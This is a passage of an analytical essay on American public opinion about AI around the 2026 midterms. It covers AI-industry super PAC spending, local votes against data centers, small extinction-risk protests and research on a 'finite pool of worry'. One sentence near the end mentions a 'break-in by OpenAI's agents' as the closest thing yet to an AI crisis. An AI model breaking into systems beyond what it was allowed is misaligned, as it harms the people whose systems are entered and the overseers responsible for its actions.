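Political spending by AI companies and their investors also offers some evidence about public opinion. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) analysed the federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for the news site The Intercept. One network, Leading the Future, received money from OpenAI's president and investors. Its rival, Public First, supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

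The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Of this, $21.3 million was spent on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. HR NEWS (2026) puts the spending at about $13.2 million for him and $8.2 million against. He lost by about four points. The result is hard to attribute to either network because another group spent $10 million supporting the winner.

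Both networks then largely withdrew. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a closely linked group put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race in the final weeks. The Republican senator the group supported lost. If Sledge's total included none of the group's spending, adding it would raise the share to about 12 percent.

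Observers told The Intercept that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. Fear of a backlash is a plausible reason for Leading the Future to stay out of most races, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Public First did the same even though most voters agree with it about regulation. Donors also have reason to support candidates who are certain to win, because winners write the laws.

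Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, said the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and about unwanted AI systems that might take jobs and "maybe kill us all". He may well be right, but spending records can't show which of these complaints worried the donors.

### Why people oppose data centers

In the exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In Quinnipiac's September poll, majorities of Democrats (85 percent), independents (76 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) were also opposed.

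People have acted on this view. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a tracking website that counts 268 local opposition groups in 37 states, with more than 300,000 people in total. The number of people is the website's own claim and may include many who only joined a group online. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that hundreds of residents of one New Jersey congressional district came to meetings about a data center. Developers had cancelled projects worth more than $260 billion by October.

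Voters also approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centers. Talking Points Memo counts 40 of 41. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count 44 of 47 in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* and report that 77 percent of 265,967 votes were in favour. That is close to the exit poll's 76 percent, so people seem to vote as they tell pollsters they would. But these votes took place where opponents were already organised enough to get a measure on the ballot.

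The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Any fear for human survival would fall in this last group, and probably makes up a small part of it. One person in the group wanted developers to prove AI "safe before any massive full scale deployment", which could refer to extinction or to much more ordinary harms.

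Job loss was not among the reported reasons, but Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for people's fear of losing their work to AI. His view has some support. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. People who already dislike AI may cite noise and water use because these are easier to explain to an interviewer.

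Researchers could separate these motives by describing different buildings to randomly chosen groups. One group would hear about an ordinary data center, another about a silent one whose owner paid for its power and water, and a third about a warehouse with the same noise and traffic as the ordinary data center. Anyone who objects to the silent data center probably objects to AI itself. The researchers could then ask those people whether they were thinking of jobs, the power of companies or human survival.

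Opposition to data centers could slow AI development, whatever the opponents' motives. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised to halt new construction. However, companies can build elsewhere. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise but, like a person who stops using a chatbot, does little to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

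### Protests about extinction

Protests about extinction risk are tiny by comparison. In June 2025, about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office for a protest organized by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. That September, a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A London march in February 2026 drew perhaps a few hundred people, whose complaints ranged from low-quality AI content to human extinction. All of these protests came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have led more people to join.

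Many more people have signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, but signing takes a minute and signatories can live anywhere. Fear of a catastrophe can bring out large crowds, as it did at the New York disarmament march of 1982, but those marchers had a specific demand and a president they could blame. Opponents of a data center can attend a hearing in their own town, before officials who have the power to reject the project. It is much less obvious where someone worried about superintelligence should go or whom they should persuade.

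### Is worry finite?

People might also fail to act on extinction risk because they are worried about other things. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber described people as having a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. She drew on a study of Argentine farmers whose worry about some risks fell as their worry about others rose. On this view, the war in Iran and high prices left Americans with little worry to spare for AI.

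Later tests, mostly about climate change, support only part of the idea. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) reported that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". But searches measure attention, and people can stop searching for something they still fear. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) surveyed one group of Americans both during and after the recession of 2007–2009 and found little evidence that economic hardship reduced their belief in climate change.

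The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because a new danger suddenly dominated the news. In a 2021 study, Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic and found no sign that it had displaced concern about the climate. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 grew, but people who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate. People's attention therefore seems to be limited, but their worry about one danger tends to spread to others.

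AI fits this pattern, since concern about one of its dangers does not seem to reduce concern about the others. A war could therefore push AI out of the news and down voters' lists of priorities without making anyone less afraid of it. Anger about data centers probably doesn't reduce fear of extinction either, although it may take up activists' and legislators' time.

### Does it take a crisis?

At the discussion where Jain presented The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to voters, and said he worried that the answer was "a crisis". Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it.

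The events of autumn 2026 count against the strong version of this claim. Voters turned against data centers without any disaster, after seeing construction nearby and higher bills. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that many now judge data centers from the experience of living near one. Jain's own poll also suggests that gradual exposure can be enough to change opinion. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common.

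Politicians also helped turn the concern into votes by giving people who disliked data centers candidates who opposed them. Will Lawrence, who won a Republican seat in Michigan, began campaigning against data centers early, and his first television advertisement warned voters about "tech billionaires".

A defender of the crisis theory can fairly reply that this mobilization was about local nuisances and living costs, so it doesn't show what would make people act on extinction. But the closest thing to a crisis so far, the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the warnings that followed, did not lead to mass protests over extinction either. Perhaps it was too small, since nobody died. A larger incident might prompt more action, although public attention to nuclear war faded within months of the Cuban missile crisis.

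An incident is also more likely to produce action if people can do something about it immediately. Residents can ask a town council to refuse a data center, but town councils don't hold hearings on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence could give worried voters a similar way to act if Congress voted on it, because they would then know which of their representatives had opposed it.
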